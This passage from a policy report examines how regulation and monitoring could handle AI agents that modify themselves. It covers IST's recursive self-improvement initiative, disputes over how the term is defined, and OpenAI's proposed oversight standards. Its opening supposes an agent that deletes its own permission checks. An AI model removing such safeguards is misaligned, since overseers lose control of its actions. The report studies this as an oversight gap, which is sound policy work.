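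An assessment of ability also misses an agent that becomes less safe without becoming more capable. An agent that deletes its permission checks, for example, gains no ability that its model lacked. Liability for harm would cover that case, but only after the harm had happened.

### Proposals since August 2026

*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (11 August 2026) announces the project closest to this question. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is running the research programme in partnership with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Krystal Jackson, IST's director for AI security research, leads the programme, which has an initial grant of $875,000. IST says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause in development.

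Its project page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or underlying code, becoming meaningfully more capable, and using the improved version to improve further. This definition fairly clearly includes changes to the scaffold but hardly covers memory, and it leaves out an agent that changes itself for the worse. The programme's aims are broader and include ways to monitor "systems that can modify their own behavior" and to escalate concerns about them. The page lists the thresholds as still to be developed and gives no figures.

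Companies disagree as much as researchers do about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* explains that some apply the term whenever AI helps improve a model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Under the narrower meaning, which Anthropic uses, an agent could rewrite its notes, tools and permissions for years without this counting as recursive self-improvement.

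In September OpenAI proposed international technical standards for the most advanced models. The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), reports that these would include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, and procedures for reporting incidents. National governments would decide whether to make the standards law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system or a compulsory check before release. A trigger for immediate review would serve some of the same purpose as the test for a material change, but it would apply only to frontier companies.

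Any such standard will need data that regulators don't have. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading laboratories on how much of their research AI now does, how much computing goes to experiments AI directs, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from ideas AI produced.
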